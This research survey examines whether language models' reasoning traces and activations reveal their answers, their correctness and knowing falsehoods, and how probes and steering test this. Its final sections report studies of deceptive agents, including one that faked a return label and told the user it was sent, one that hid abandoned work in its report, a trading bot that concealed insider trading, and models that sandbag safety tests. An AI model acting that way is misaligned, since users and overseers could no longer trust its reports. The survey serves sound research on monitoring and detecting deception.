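To test whether a reasoning step affects the answer, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems a model had solved correctly, corrupted one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They counted the error as having propagated if the model then reached a wrong answer. For Gemma 2 9B, this happened in 3.9% of continuations on grade-school arithmetic, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's normal accuracy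 on the three was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%.

However, Jia and Mu had changed numbers or operations in the arithmetic problems and inserted false statements in the others, so they also tried each kind of error on the other kind of task. False statements propagated in only 6.5% of continuations on grade-school arithmetic, and numerical errors propagated in 64.5% on the multi-step arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. They attribute nearly all of the explained variation to difficulty. But the kind of error clearly mattered on the BIG-Bench Hard arithmetic, where false statements had propagated in no more than about 24% of continuations.

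Difficulty here means how often a particular model gets such problems right, so a stronger model's answer may not depend on its trace for problems where a weaker model's does. Training also matters, since errors propagated less often in a distilled reasoning model and difficulty had less effect on how often they did.

Jia and Mu argue that the reasoning trace carries no signal on easy tasks, and that on hard tasks errors propagate before a monitor can intervene. The claim about hard tasks seems too pessimistic, because a monitor can read an error that propagates through the text and still stop the answer from taking effect.

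Scalena and colleagues ran a related test on competition mathematics with gpt-oss-20b. They altered some of the numbers in the trace either before the commitment boundary, with the rest of the trace removed, or after it, with the whole trace kept. With 20% of the numbers altered, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the changes came before the boundary and 95% when they came after. With half altered, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs. The text before the boundary matters more, but altering half the numbers after it still changed more than a quarter of the answers.

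If changing a number near the end of a finished trace changes the model's answer, that does not prove the passage helped to produce the original answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that a model given a finished trace tends to read off the answer stated in it instead of retracing the steps. The changed number can therefore mislead a model that would have reached the original answer without that passage. When the researchers stopped small Qwen models partway through writing solutions to grade-school problems, accuracy was 14% after the second step, 27% after the third and 56% at the end. Those models did need to write the steps, even if they would have skipped them when reading a finished trace.

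### Answers decoded before any reasoning

If a probe can predict a model's answer before the trace begins, it seems more likely that the model had already settled on that answer. Cox and colleagues found that probes could do this in Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, which had been trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.988 when the task was to spot anachronisms or judge whether behavior was socially acceptable, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped most. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers.

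They then steered each model by adding a multiple of the probe's direction w to the activation at every token as the model wrote its response, to push it towards "yes" or "no". This flipped more answers than equally large pushes in random directions at right angles to w. The comparison is necessary because any large enough push damages the model's reasoning, and a model that is guessing on a yes-or-no question changes its answer about half the time.

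Steering also changed the reasoning. One model correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi in a basketball setting to be implausible. Under steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases, a model stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow. In GPT-OSS 20B, which is a reasoning model, the probe still predicted answers with some success, but steering seldom changed them.

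Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with reasoning models. They used linear probes to predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool or reply without one. Before the first reasoning token, the probes did this with an AUROC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. The predictions became less accurate early in the trace and nearly perfect by its end. The probes' early and final predictions agreed more than 80% of the time.

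At the strongest setting, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the benchmark and which way the steering pushed. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool available was a volume control. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music, but under steering it set the volume to 100.

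### From "decodable" to "decided"

The argument that such a model had already decided has several premises:

1. A probe predicts the eventual answer from early activations.
2. It does so by reading an answer the model has formed, and not some feature of the question that tends to go with that answer.
3. The model would give that answer if it stopped now.
4. The reasoning still to come will not change it.
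5. The final answer comes from this early state and not from the later steps.

Accuracy on held-out questions shows only that the probe predicts the answer. For example, a question like those in the anachronism task might ask whether "Napoleon checked his phone before the battle" contains an anachronism. Anyone can guess that the model will say yes, even without access to the model, and a probe may be doing the same. If the activations represent a modern device and a historical figure, a direction sensitive to that combination will predict "yes" whether or not the model has drawn the conclusion. Cox and colleagues think their directions represent general concepts such as implausibility, not a stored answer.

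The tool-calling study has a similar problem. Some of its prompts offer no tools, so the prompt alone determines whether the model can call one. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained only on the text would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Even when a model's answer is certain in advance, the model may not have settled on it yet. Someone with a calculator can predict that a competent model will answer 408 to 17 × 24, but the model may still need its trace to work that out.

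Random sampling also limits what any probe can predict before the trace begins. A model's activations at the end of a given prompt are the same on every run, but the words it then samples can differ, and so can its answers. If 60 of 100 runs end in "yes", even the best possible probe will be right on only about 60 of the 100. It has found a tendency toward "yes", which the reasoning in a given run may or may not confirm.

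Questions that the model gets wrong make a better test, because the correct answer and the model's own answer differ. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, probed Qwen3-8B on 102 such questions. The probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5%, so it was not simply detecting the correct answer. These predictions came from many points in the trace, not just the start. But across all questions, the probe also did much better than its baseline before the trace had mentioned any option letter.

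Han and colleagues also warn that a probe may detect the option the model is about to write, which is a less obvious confound. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and took activations from the token just before the trace first named a wrong candidate. One probe predicted the candidate about to appear with 96.6% accuracy. Another, trained on the same activations to predict the final answer, reached 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. With Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, the final answer was much easier to decode than the option about to appear. The models, tasks, probes and positions all differed, so Han and colleagues cannot say why the results were reversed. They also failed to reproduce early decoding on a 7-billion-parameter distilled model. A quarter of the way through the trace, the probe was right 29.4% of the time, against 26.7% for always choosing the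 most common letter. But that probe was given only 64 tokens at a time, so this is weak evidence against Boppana and colleagues.

An easier check is to stop the model and see whether it gives the answer the probe decoded. On MMLU-Redux, these forced answers broadly support the probe. In other experiments, the model's activations contained the right information but its answers did not reflect it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on trials in which a model had given the wrong value, and the probe recovered the right value 73.9% of the time. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B a task that requires tracking nested brackets. A probe could read the nesting depth with 82% accuracy, yet the model failed every problem.

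On the anachronism task, the answer could be decoded almost perfectly before the model wrote its reasoning. Yet when Cox and colleagues replaced that reasoning with a misleading argument, more than half of the answers flipped in every model. The models would rarely have written such an argument themselves, so their answers were predictable in ordinary use. But different reasoning could still change those answers, which matters if a web page or a tool can insert text into the trace.

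### What steering shows

Steering experiments provide evidence about the remaining premise, that the final answer comes from the early state. If pushing a model's activations in one direction changes answers far more often than equally large pushes in other directions, activity in that direction can influence the answer. This does not show that the influence occurs before the reasoning, because both Cox and colleagues and Esakkiraja and colleagues kept pushing while the model wrote, up to and including the answer. A direction that only made the word "yes" more likely at the end would also change answers.

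The invented premise about Messi shows that the push affected more than the last word. But once the claim that Messi plays basketball is in the trace, the model could draw its conclusion from that claim, as the ordinary view of reasoning holds. Cox and colleagues reply that in other cases the answer changed while the premises stayed true, so the text cannot have caused the change. However, a direct push on the final word would also produce those cases. Stopping the push before the model states its answer would help to tell these explanations apart, but Cox and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

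Steering can also make a model reach an answer in a way it normally does not. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, changed a single activation at the end of a prompt that asked for an immediate answer. On 25 tasks, this raised the accuracy of LLaMA 3.1 8B from 46% to 85%. When the model reasoned step by step, it reached 69% and wrote about ten times as much. However, they built a separate direction for each question, using activations that had already produced the correct answer when transplanted into the direct prompt. An average direction for each task gave no improvement. The experiment shows that the model can reach the answer from a suitable starting state, but not that it had the answer in its normal state.

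Failed steering is just as hard to interpret. Jia and Mu trained probes that could predict whether a model would ignore, correct or follow a spoiled step, but steering along a single probe direction didn't reliably change any of these behaviors. The model may not use the information the probe detects, or may use it in a form that adding one vector can't control.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) offers some support for the first explanation. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into a small number of active features, and ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe and by how strongly they affected the model's output. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output far more often than removing features that only the probe relied on. Much of what a probe uses may therefore have little effect on the behavior it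 predicts.

Changing an activation can strongly affect what a model writes next but barely affect its final answer. In experiments with puzzles, Han and colleagues replaced the activation from just before the model named one candidate with the one from just before it named another. The next candidate named changed accordingly in 70% of cases. The final answer changed in 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they left the activations alone.

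## Whether the activations show that the answer is right

An answer can settle early and still be wrong. A correctness probe tries to predict whether the final answer matches a reference, such as the answer key of a mathematics benchmark, but it can easily learn something else that tends to go with correctness. It might learn confidence, which is how much probability the model puts on its answer. A model that puts 95% on Sydney as the capital of Australia is confident and wrong. It might also learn the likelihood of the text, which is how probable the written words are under the model. A fluent proof with a dropped minus sign may be more likely than a clumsy proof that works. The most troublesome alternative is difficulty, the share of attempts at a question that a given model gets wrong, because it is the same for correct and incorrect attempts at the same question.

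In 2025, Zhang and colleagues trained probes to predict correctness at the points where a trace states an intermediate answer. The probes reached AUROCs above 0.9, according to the review in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026). *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reported an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. Researchers have since mostly examined how much of this performance came from detecting the difficulty of the problem.

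### The difficulty confound

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, once each. A probe has learned only to tell easy questions from hard ones. The probe scores every answer to an easy question 0.9 and every answer to a hard one 0.1.

| Questions | Right answers | Wrong answers | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 10 | 90 | 0.1 |

The 100 right and 100 wrong answers make 10,000 pairs. In 90 × 90 = 8,100 of them, the right answer is to an easy question and the wrong one to a hard question, so the probe ranks them correctly. In 90 × 10 + 10 × 90 = 1,800 pairs, both questions are equally difficult and the scores tie, which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore

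(8,100 + 900) / 10,000 = 0.90.

Now suppose the model answers one easy question many times and gets it wrong some of the time. The probe gives every answer a score of 0.9, so every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, and the AUROC is 0.50.

Bulut puts this in a formula. If λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question, then

AUROC (all pairs) = λ × AUROC (same question) + (1 − λ) × AUROC (different questions).

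With one attempt per question, λ is zero, so the overall figure, however high, includes no comparisons between two attempts at the same question.

David sampled 750 easy and 750 hard problems from a mathematics benchmark to account for difficulty. Balancing the sample does not remove the confound, which is also present in the balanced toy example. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor given only the half each problem came from would score about 0.77. After four tokens, David's probe scored 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half. These separate scores are more informative, though problems within a half still differ in difficulty, and David had only one trace for each problem. The model was also limited to 512 tokens, so some failures may be traces that reached the limit before the model finished.

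To hold difficulty fixed, Bulut used a public collection of 256 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 at each of 128 mathematics problems. A probe built using David's method scored 0.849 across problems after four tokens, almost exactly David's result. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts to compare, the same probe scored 0.496 (confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it stayed at chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens. The score across problems also fell, to 0.586 by the sixteenth token. Bulut's explanation is that the first few activations still carry information about the prompt, including how hard the problem is, and that this information fades as the model writes.

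A problem's difficulty alone can predict whether an answer is right, without using activations. Bulut scored each attempt by the share of the other attempts at the same problem that succeeded. This gave an AUROC of 0.981 across problems on this collection, and 0.873 on 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1, where usually only one other attempt was available. The published probes that Bulut reviewed scored between 0.79 and 0.95.

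Early activations may still contain some information about how an attempt is going. Bulut trained a new probe after subtracting each problem's average activation, and it scored 0.556 at 32 tokens and slightly less after that. For three of the 22 problems, a probe fitted to that problem alone separated right from wrong attempts well from the start. In two of those three, the failed attempts were only a quarter to a sixth as long as the successful ones, because the model had answered with hardly any reasoning. Bulut also had to recompute the activations with a compressed copy of the model, which may have hidden a faint signal.

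Features of a question other than difficulty can also stand in for correctness. A test might combine easy questions about old events with questions about events after the model's training data ends. The model gets the first group right and the second wrong, so a probe that only detects "2025" in the prompt seems to detect correctness. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adds obscure questions about older facts, which the model also gets wrong, so an older date no longer implies a correct answer. It then compares the probe with a classifier given only features of the prompt, such as its year, subject, length and keywords. Only the amount by which the probe outperforms that classifier is evidence about the model's internal state.

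### Two answers to the same question

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, made both comparisons. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for each token. It answered synthetic logic questions, several times each, and the probe read the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. This restriction matters because the probe may otherwise only be checking an answer that is already in the text. In an earlier test, Kirin had cut each answer just before its "final answer" line, and an audit found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then.

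On a first set of questions, the probe scored 0.758, and a baseline using the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens scored 0.515. On a second set, Kirin added six facts about the question to the baseline, including the number of steps in the proof. The baseline then scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Together they scored 0.734, but the interval for the gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109. Across questions, most of the probe's apparent advantage disappeared once the baseline included difficulty.

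Some signal remained when comparing answers to the same question. Given one right and one wrong answer, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. But a classifier based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so a probe was not needed to find the signal. Kirin also found a probable explanation for the signal. In most pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner, and the probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the rest. It may therefore have largely detected that the model was about to rush to an answer. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on grade-school mathematics and 57% on a second version of the model, neither of which is clearly different from chance.

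These results fit with Bulut's better than they seem to. Kirin's answers were at most 448 tokens long, so 48 tokens covered a fair part of the reasoning, whereas reasoning traces on competition mathematics are often thousands of tokens long. The start of a long trace may contain little about its outcome because the model has done little of its reasoning by then.

Probes do better on finished answers. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, trained a hidden-state verifier, a small network that scores several complete solutions to a problem so that a system can return the best one. It takes the activation at the end of each reasoning step and passes the sequence through a two-layer transformer with about 2 million parameters. For each right solution i and wrong solution j to the same problem, with scores s_i and s_j, the training penalty is

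log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))).

The penalty is 0.13 if the right solution scores 2 higher than the wrong one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. Because the penalty depends only on this difference, adding the same amount to the score of every solution to a hard problem doesn't change it. The verifier therefore cannot lower its penalty by learning which problems are hard.

On grade-school problems solved by Qwen3-1.7B, the verifier's AUROC within problems was 0.69 to 0.72, depending on which activations it used. A text-only network of similar size scored 0.52. When choosing among eight solutions, the best version of the verifier picked a right one for 86.9% of problems, and the text-only network did so for 82.2%. However, Li and Zhu trained the text-only network from scratch, and it had barely learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A 7-billion-parameter language model trained to grade mathematics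 did about as well as the verifier on grade-school problems and better on harder ones. The verifier's clearest advantage is that it needs roughly a hundred-thousandth of that model's computation per solution.

Most of these experiments had Qwen3's reasoning mode switched off. With it on, the verifier worked better without the reasoning trace. On a harder set of problems solved by Qwen3-4B, its AUROC within problems was 0.672 using the whole output and 0.884 using only the part after the trace. Li and Zhu suggest that activations in the trace reflect the model's reasoning at that moment, which may contain a mistake it later corrects. The large improvement in AUROC raised the accuracy of the chosen answers only from 86.3% to 87.0%. A better ranking helps only on problems where the eight solutions include both right and wrong ones.

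Even when a probe compares answers to the same question, it could be relying on their wording, because right and wrong answers may be worded differently. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) tested this on science questions with ready-made answer options. It reports that a linear probe on one layer picked the right option for 68.6% of questions, but that those activations also contained some information about the option's wording. Using only the change in activations from one layer to the next removed nearly all of that information, and accuracy fell to 62.2%. The lost accuracy may have come from the wording or from useful information that the subtraction also removed.

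### Finding that a trace fails and finding where

"Correct" is also ambiguous partway through a trace. It can mean that the model will end with the right answer, or that the right answer is still within reach. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) separates these meanings with a number puzzle, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. In one example, the target is 425 and the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. The trace multiplies 6 by 75 to get 450, then abandons that route and starts again. The target was still reachable, since 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 / 10) = 425.

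They trained a model with just 3 million parameters on such traces, and linear probes could decode both properties from its activations. The AUROC for eventual success rose to about 0.94 by the end of the trace. The directions for the two properties were related but far from identical, at about 60 degrees apart where they agreed best. Steering the model along these directions did not reliably help it solve puzzles, much as Jia and Mu found with their probe directions.

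Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, applied a similar distinction to real reasoning models. They collected 144,000 traces on hard mathematics problems from each of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, both in reasoning mode. For the traces that ended in a wrong answer, they went back to the start and to roughly every second step, and had the model continue afresh from there, usually 8 times and sometimes 16. The share of these continuations that succeed estimates the chance of recovery from that point. An invented trace shows how they then find the step that ruined it:

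| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations that succeed | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Best rate from here on | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |

The rate drops at step 2 but recovers at step 3. To avoid counting such temporary drops as failures, the second row shows the highest rate at the current step or any later one. The failing step is the first at which this value is 0.1 or less, here step 4. If the value is that low before any reasoning, the problem is beyond the model. If it never drops that low, the trace is a near miss, and another attempt from its last step might well succeed. For the 8B model, about 53% of wrong traces were on problems beyond it, 38% had a failing step and 9% were near misses.

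Subhnil and colleagues then trained a small transformer probe to predict only whether the final answer is correct, using activations from two layers at each step of the trace. At the final step, its AUROC on new problems was 0.81 for both models. Their text baseline used eleven features of the trace, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked and where the answer appeared, and scored 0.78 and 0.77. Adding the probe's score to these features raised the AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041. This gain is statistically clear, so the activations contain information that those eleven features miss, though a language model reading the whole trace might have found it too. On its own, the probe beat the text baseline by about 0.036, less than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for concluding that a probe uses information in the activations. When they removed the influence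 of difficulty, trace length and three other variables from the probe's score, its AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72.

The probe was also well calibrated. For example, about 80% of the traces it scored at 0.8 were right. Yet with a cutoff of 0.5, it passed 81% of the 8B model's traces with a failing step and 47% of its near misses. Calibration does not prevent this, because 20 of every 100 traces with a calibrated score of 0.8 are wrong, and a cutoff of 0.5 passes all 20. Only about 17% of all the traces were wrong, so most scores were high. A stricter cutoff would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms.

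Which kind of failure scores lower depends on how the probe was trained, so a lower score does not necessarily indicate a worse kind of failure. This probe usually scored traces with a failing step above near misses. A second probe used the same activations but was trained on the success rates of the continuations, and it usually scored near misses higher.

Finding the failing step was harder than detecting that the trace had failed. The probe's score hardly changed at the failing step. For the 8B model, it was only 0.005 lower than at other steps in similar positions. Subhnil and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on the failing steps and let it use the completed trace. They compared it with a rule that ignores the content and always guesses a step the same fraction of the way through the trace, which works well because failing steps tend to come late. For the 4B model, the probe landed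 within two steps of the right place 46.3% of the time and the rule 46.9%. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging five probes gave a lead of 2.6 percentage points over the rule under one training setup and no clear lead under the other. For the 8B model, they tested only a probe trained on success rates, which scored 42.9%, against 50.3% for the rule.

This is weak evidence that the activations don't contain the location of the failure. The labels are based on a few continuations per step, and because of a data extraction error, the activations came from slightly too early in the trace. For about half the traces, the activation meant to represent the last step came from an earlier one. The two tasks also differ in principle, because evidence of failure can build up across a whole trace, while locating the failure requires a signal that changes at one step.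 Whether a step is fatal also depends on whether the model would have recovered from it, which may not be settled when the model writes the step.

### When the model's verdict is wrong but its activations are right

In one recent experiment, a probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions much more accurately than the model's own answers did. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a conclusion and asked it to say in one word whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe, tested on logical structures absent from its training data, had an accuracy of 89.8% and an AUROC of 0.964.

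Villuri and colleagues traced where the information was lost. Before a model produces a token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and here it picks the highest-scoring token. The margin is the logit for "YES" minus the logit for "NO", so the model answers "YES" when the margin is above zero. The margin was usually higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887, but it was above zero for all 1,200 conclusions. On average it was 4.6 standard deviations too high. Suppose the margins are 5 and 4 for two valid conclusions and 2 and 1 for two invalid ones. The margins rank the conclusions perfectly, but the model answers "YES" to all four, whereas a cutoff of 3 would make all four answers right.

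This readout is miscalibrated. The model's outputs rank the conclusions well, but its cutoff between the two answers is in the wrong place. Moving the cutoff to about 2.9 raised accuracy on new logical structures from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect, because it centered the margins on zero and mostly preserved their order. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy fell steadily as the margins moved away from zero.

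Most of what the probe detected was therefore available from the model's outputs alone. The probe's lead over the margin was 0.076 for the smallest model and about 0.01 for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Even a small lead can be useful. On the 82 questions the 4B model got wrong, a probe's verdict was right 63% of the time.

Some of the probe's success also came from the conclusions themselves, since a negated sentence can sound implausible whatever the premises are. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still scored 0.817. They then used a task without such clues, where the model had to say whether a series of moves on a grid ended at a given position. On short paths, the probe scored 0.704 and the margin scored 0.587. On longer paths, which the model could not follow, both scored close to chance.

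The experiment has limited bearing on reasoning models because its main test allowed the model only one word. When the 0.6B model could reason first, its accuracy rose to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's. Probes also lost their advantage when models had to write out a conclusion instead of judging one. Many wrong answers were obvious fragments, and for the 4B model, ten visible features of the answer, including its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, against 0.818 for the probe.

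### Which uses need a probability

Some uses of a correctness probe need only a ranking. To return the best of eight solutions, a system has to rank a correct one first, so the scores can be on any scale. A ranking is also enough for a reviewer who has time to check the 50 most doubtful answers out of 1,000, or for a system that declines to answer the least promising 30% of questions. Kirin tested the last of these uses on finished answers and raised accuracy on the remaining ones by 4.2 percentage points. Kirin also found that when several answers to each question could be compared for agreement, the probe on early tokens added nothing measurable.

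These uses need different rankings, however. Choosing among solutions to one problem requires ranking those solutions, and a probe that detects only difficulty can't help because they all share the same problem. Such a probe may be enough for deciding which problems to send to a stronger model, since that requires a ranking across problems.

Other decisions need an accurate probability. If a review costs $1 and an undetected error costs $20, a review pays for itself when the chance of error is above 5%. A probe that gives 3% when the true figure is 10% will make the system skip reviews it should make, even if the probe ranks every answer perfectly. Accurate probabilities are also needed to stop a trace once its answer is probably right, or to decide when to ask for help. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), a student model can ask a teacher model questions, and a probe estimates whether the student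 will end up with the right answer. The probe's estimates were reasonably well calibrated, and more so for larger models.

An alarm with a fixed cutoff doesn't need true probabilities, but its scores must keep the same meaning from one setting to the next. Villuri and colleagues found that they didn't always. When they applied a cutoff fitted on one prompt to a differently worded one, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the average margins for the two prompts were similar and 63% to 75% if they were far apart.

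Good calibration does not make a probe suitable for every use either. The difficulty-only probe in the toy example is perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the answers it scores at 0.9 are right and 10% of those it scores at 0.1 are. It would work well for deciding which questions need a second opinion, but it would do no better than chance at choosing between two different answers to the same question.

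## Whether the model believes what it says is false

A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia may be mistaken or lying. The answer is wrong in both cases, so a correctness probe can't distinguish the two. A lie detector has to measure whether the model believes its statement.

The word "deception" covers several different things. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that helps to separate them. A user asked an agent to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent given this task reported the problem, while another wrote a text file, gave it the original file's name, emailed it, and told the user that it had sent the printable label.

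The second agent's report is a false statement because it does not match what happened. It is also a knowing falsehood if the agent believed that it had not sent the label. An agent that never saw the error could have made the same statement in good faith. If the agent had written only "I have emailed your friend about the return", the statement would have been a misleading truth. An agent has an intention to deceive if it chooses its words to make the user believe something false. It could do that with a true statement, and it could state a knowing falsehood without that intention, as an actor does on stage.

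Zhang and colleagues compare an agent's report with the record of what it had seen and done, without judging what it intended. They gave nine models 477 everyday tasks, each with a built-in pressure such as a notice from a manager or a tool that fails. Among the runs their judge could decide, the share with a misleading report ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 and 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Explicit false claims were the most common kind in seven of the eight models that misled at all. Most of the rest were concealments, in which the agent left out something it knew. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added songs to a playlist, abandoned the removals the user had also asked for, and reported only the additions. A detector of knowing falsehoods would catch many of the misleading reports but could miss this omission.

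### When a model counts as believing something

Hollinsworth and colleagues target knowing falsehoods, regardless of the model's intent. They define a response as containing a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false, given everything that came before. That context includes the reasoning trace, so a false step in the trace does not count. A knowing falsehood can be true. For example, a model that sincerely believed Sydney was the capital of Australia and answered "Canberra" to mislead the user would be lying, even though the answer is correct.

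Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three grounds for ascribing a belief to a model. The simplest is clear evidence in the conversation. If a tool reports that a test failed, they assume the model believes it failed. The second is the model's answer when nothing pushes it towards a different one. If it always answers C to a plain question but D when the prompt contains a hint, they take C as its belief, provided that the hint is the only difference and is the kind of pressure its training would make it yield to. The third is how well the model predicts its training text. If it predicts the text well and could do so only by having absorbed some fact, they count that fact as a belief.

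Who can spot a lie depends on the grounds for saying that the model believes its statement is false. When the evidence is in the conversation, any careful reader can find the lie, and Hollinsworth and colleagues call this kind contextual. All other lies are introspective, because labeling them depends on facts about the model. For example, if two models deny a hidden goal in the same words but only one has the goal, only that one is lying. Lies about well-known facts fall between the two kinds, since a model learns these facts in training but a researcher can safely assume that any competent model knows them.

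Probes could help most with introspective falsehoods, because the text alone doesn't show whether the model believes what it says is false. These falsehoods are also hard to label, so researchers mostly train probes on contextual falsehoods and hope that the probes generalize.

### Early success and the objections to it

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and another used simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic cases, including a trading bot that concealed insider trading and a model that deliberately underperformed on safety tests. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.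 The researchers still did not consider this enough for a robust defense, and noted that the probe sometimes reacted to text that was only about deception.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the released code set the threshold for the recall figures using individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary chats, rather than one average score per chat as the original paper described. With the described method, recall on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The AUROCs are unaffected because they do not depend on a threshold.

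Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), one of whom had worked on the original probes, make a more basic criticism in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They argue that evaluating a deception detector requires clear examples of deception, which the field did not have. They focus on strategic deception, which means trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve a goal.

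One objection is that apparent deception may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is likewise probably responding to a trigger, not trying to make Alice believe anything. An experimenter can try to distinguish the two by changing what the listener seems to believe. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly skeptical, habit is the more likely explanation.

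Hollinsworth and colleagues reply by dropping intention and looking for statements the model makes while knowing they are false. Smith and colleagues had already considered this option and found it promising but incomplete, because belief is open to the same doubt as intention. The model with the Alice trigger may hold no belief that contradicts its answer, or training may have taught it that the trigger changes which answer is right. Cooney and colleagues reply instead by checking whether a supposed belief also affects the model's behavior on tasks unlike those it was trained on.

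Role-play raises another difficulty, because a model that writes a character's lines may not be trying to fool the real user. In a prompt from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its ramrod posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

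A detector of knowing falsehoods should flag them whatever the model's motive, but only when the model is asserting something. Smith and colleagues consider it unclear whether a line of fiction asserts anything. Hollinsworth and colleagues use MASK conversations in their training data but add a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The reply is easier to treat as an assertion because it is about the conversation itself, though a model could still answer in character.

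Smith and colleagues also object that a prompt can change what the model believes. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini was very hard to talk out of the claim. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. Gemini may have sincerely believed it was Qwen in the first case, so a researcher who has established what a model believes in one conversation cannot assume that it believes the same thing in the next.

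Comparing a model's answers with and without pressure does not fully establish whether it believes what it says is false, because the pressure may itself have changed the belief. For example, a note that the answer key says D could persuade a model that D is correct. Evidence from within the same conversation avoids most of this problem. Cooney and colleagues look for the belief in the reasoning trace just before the lie. Smith and colleagues accept labels based on traces for current models, but point out that these labels mark deception as honest whenever the trace doesn't spell it out, so they cannot show that a detector works on such deception.

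These objections reflect a general problem. We can infer what an animal believes from what it does because we have a fair idea of what it wants, but with a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain. In a chat, the model also does nothing except talk, so a researcher has no actions to compare with its words. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents, because an agent's actions can contradict its reports.

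### Models trained to keep a secret

Cooney and colleagues tried to build the missing examples. They first surveyed seven families of openly available models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that those models believed the opposite of what they said. Most of the models were built on Llama 3.3 70B or weaker models. Llama 3.3 70B, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had studied, also gave unreliable answers about itself. When asked about four hidden habits it did not have, it claimed to have the habit on 17.5–20% of the questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

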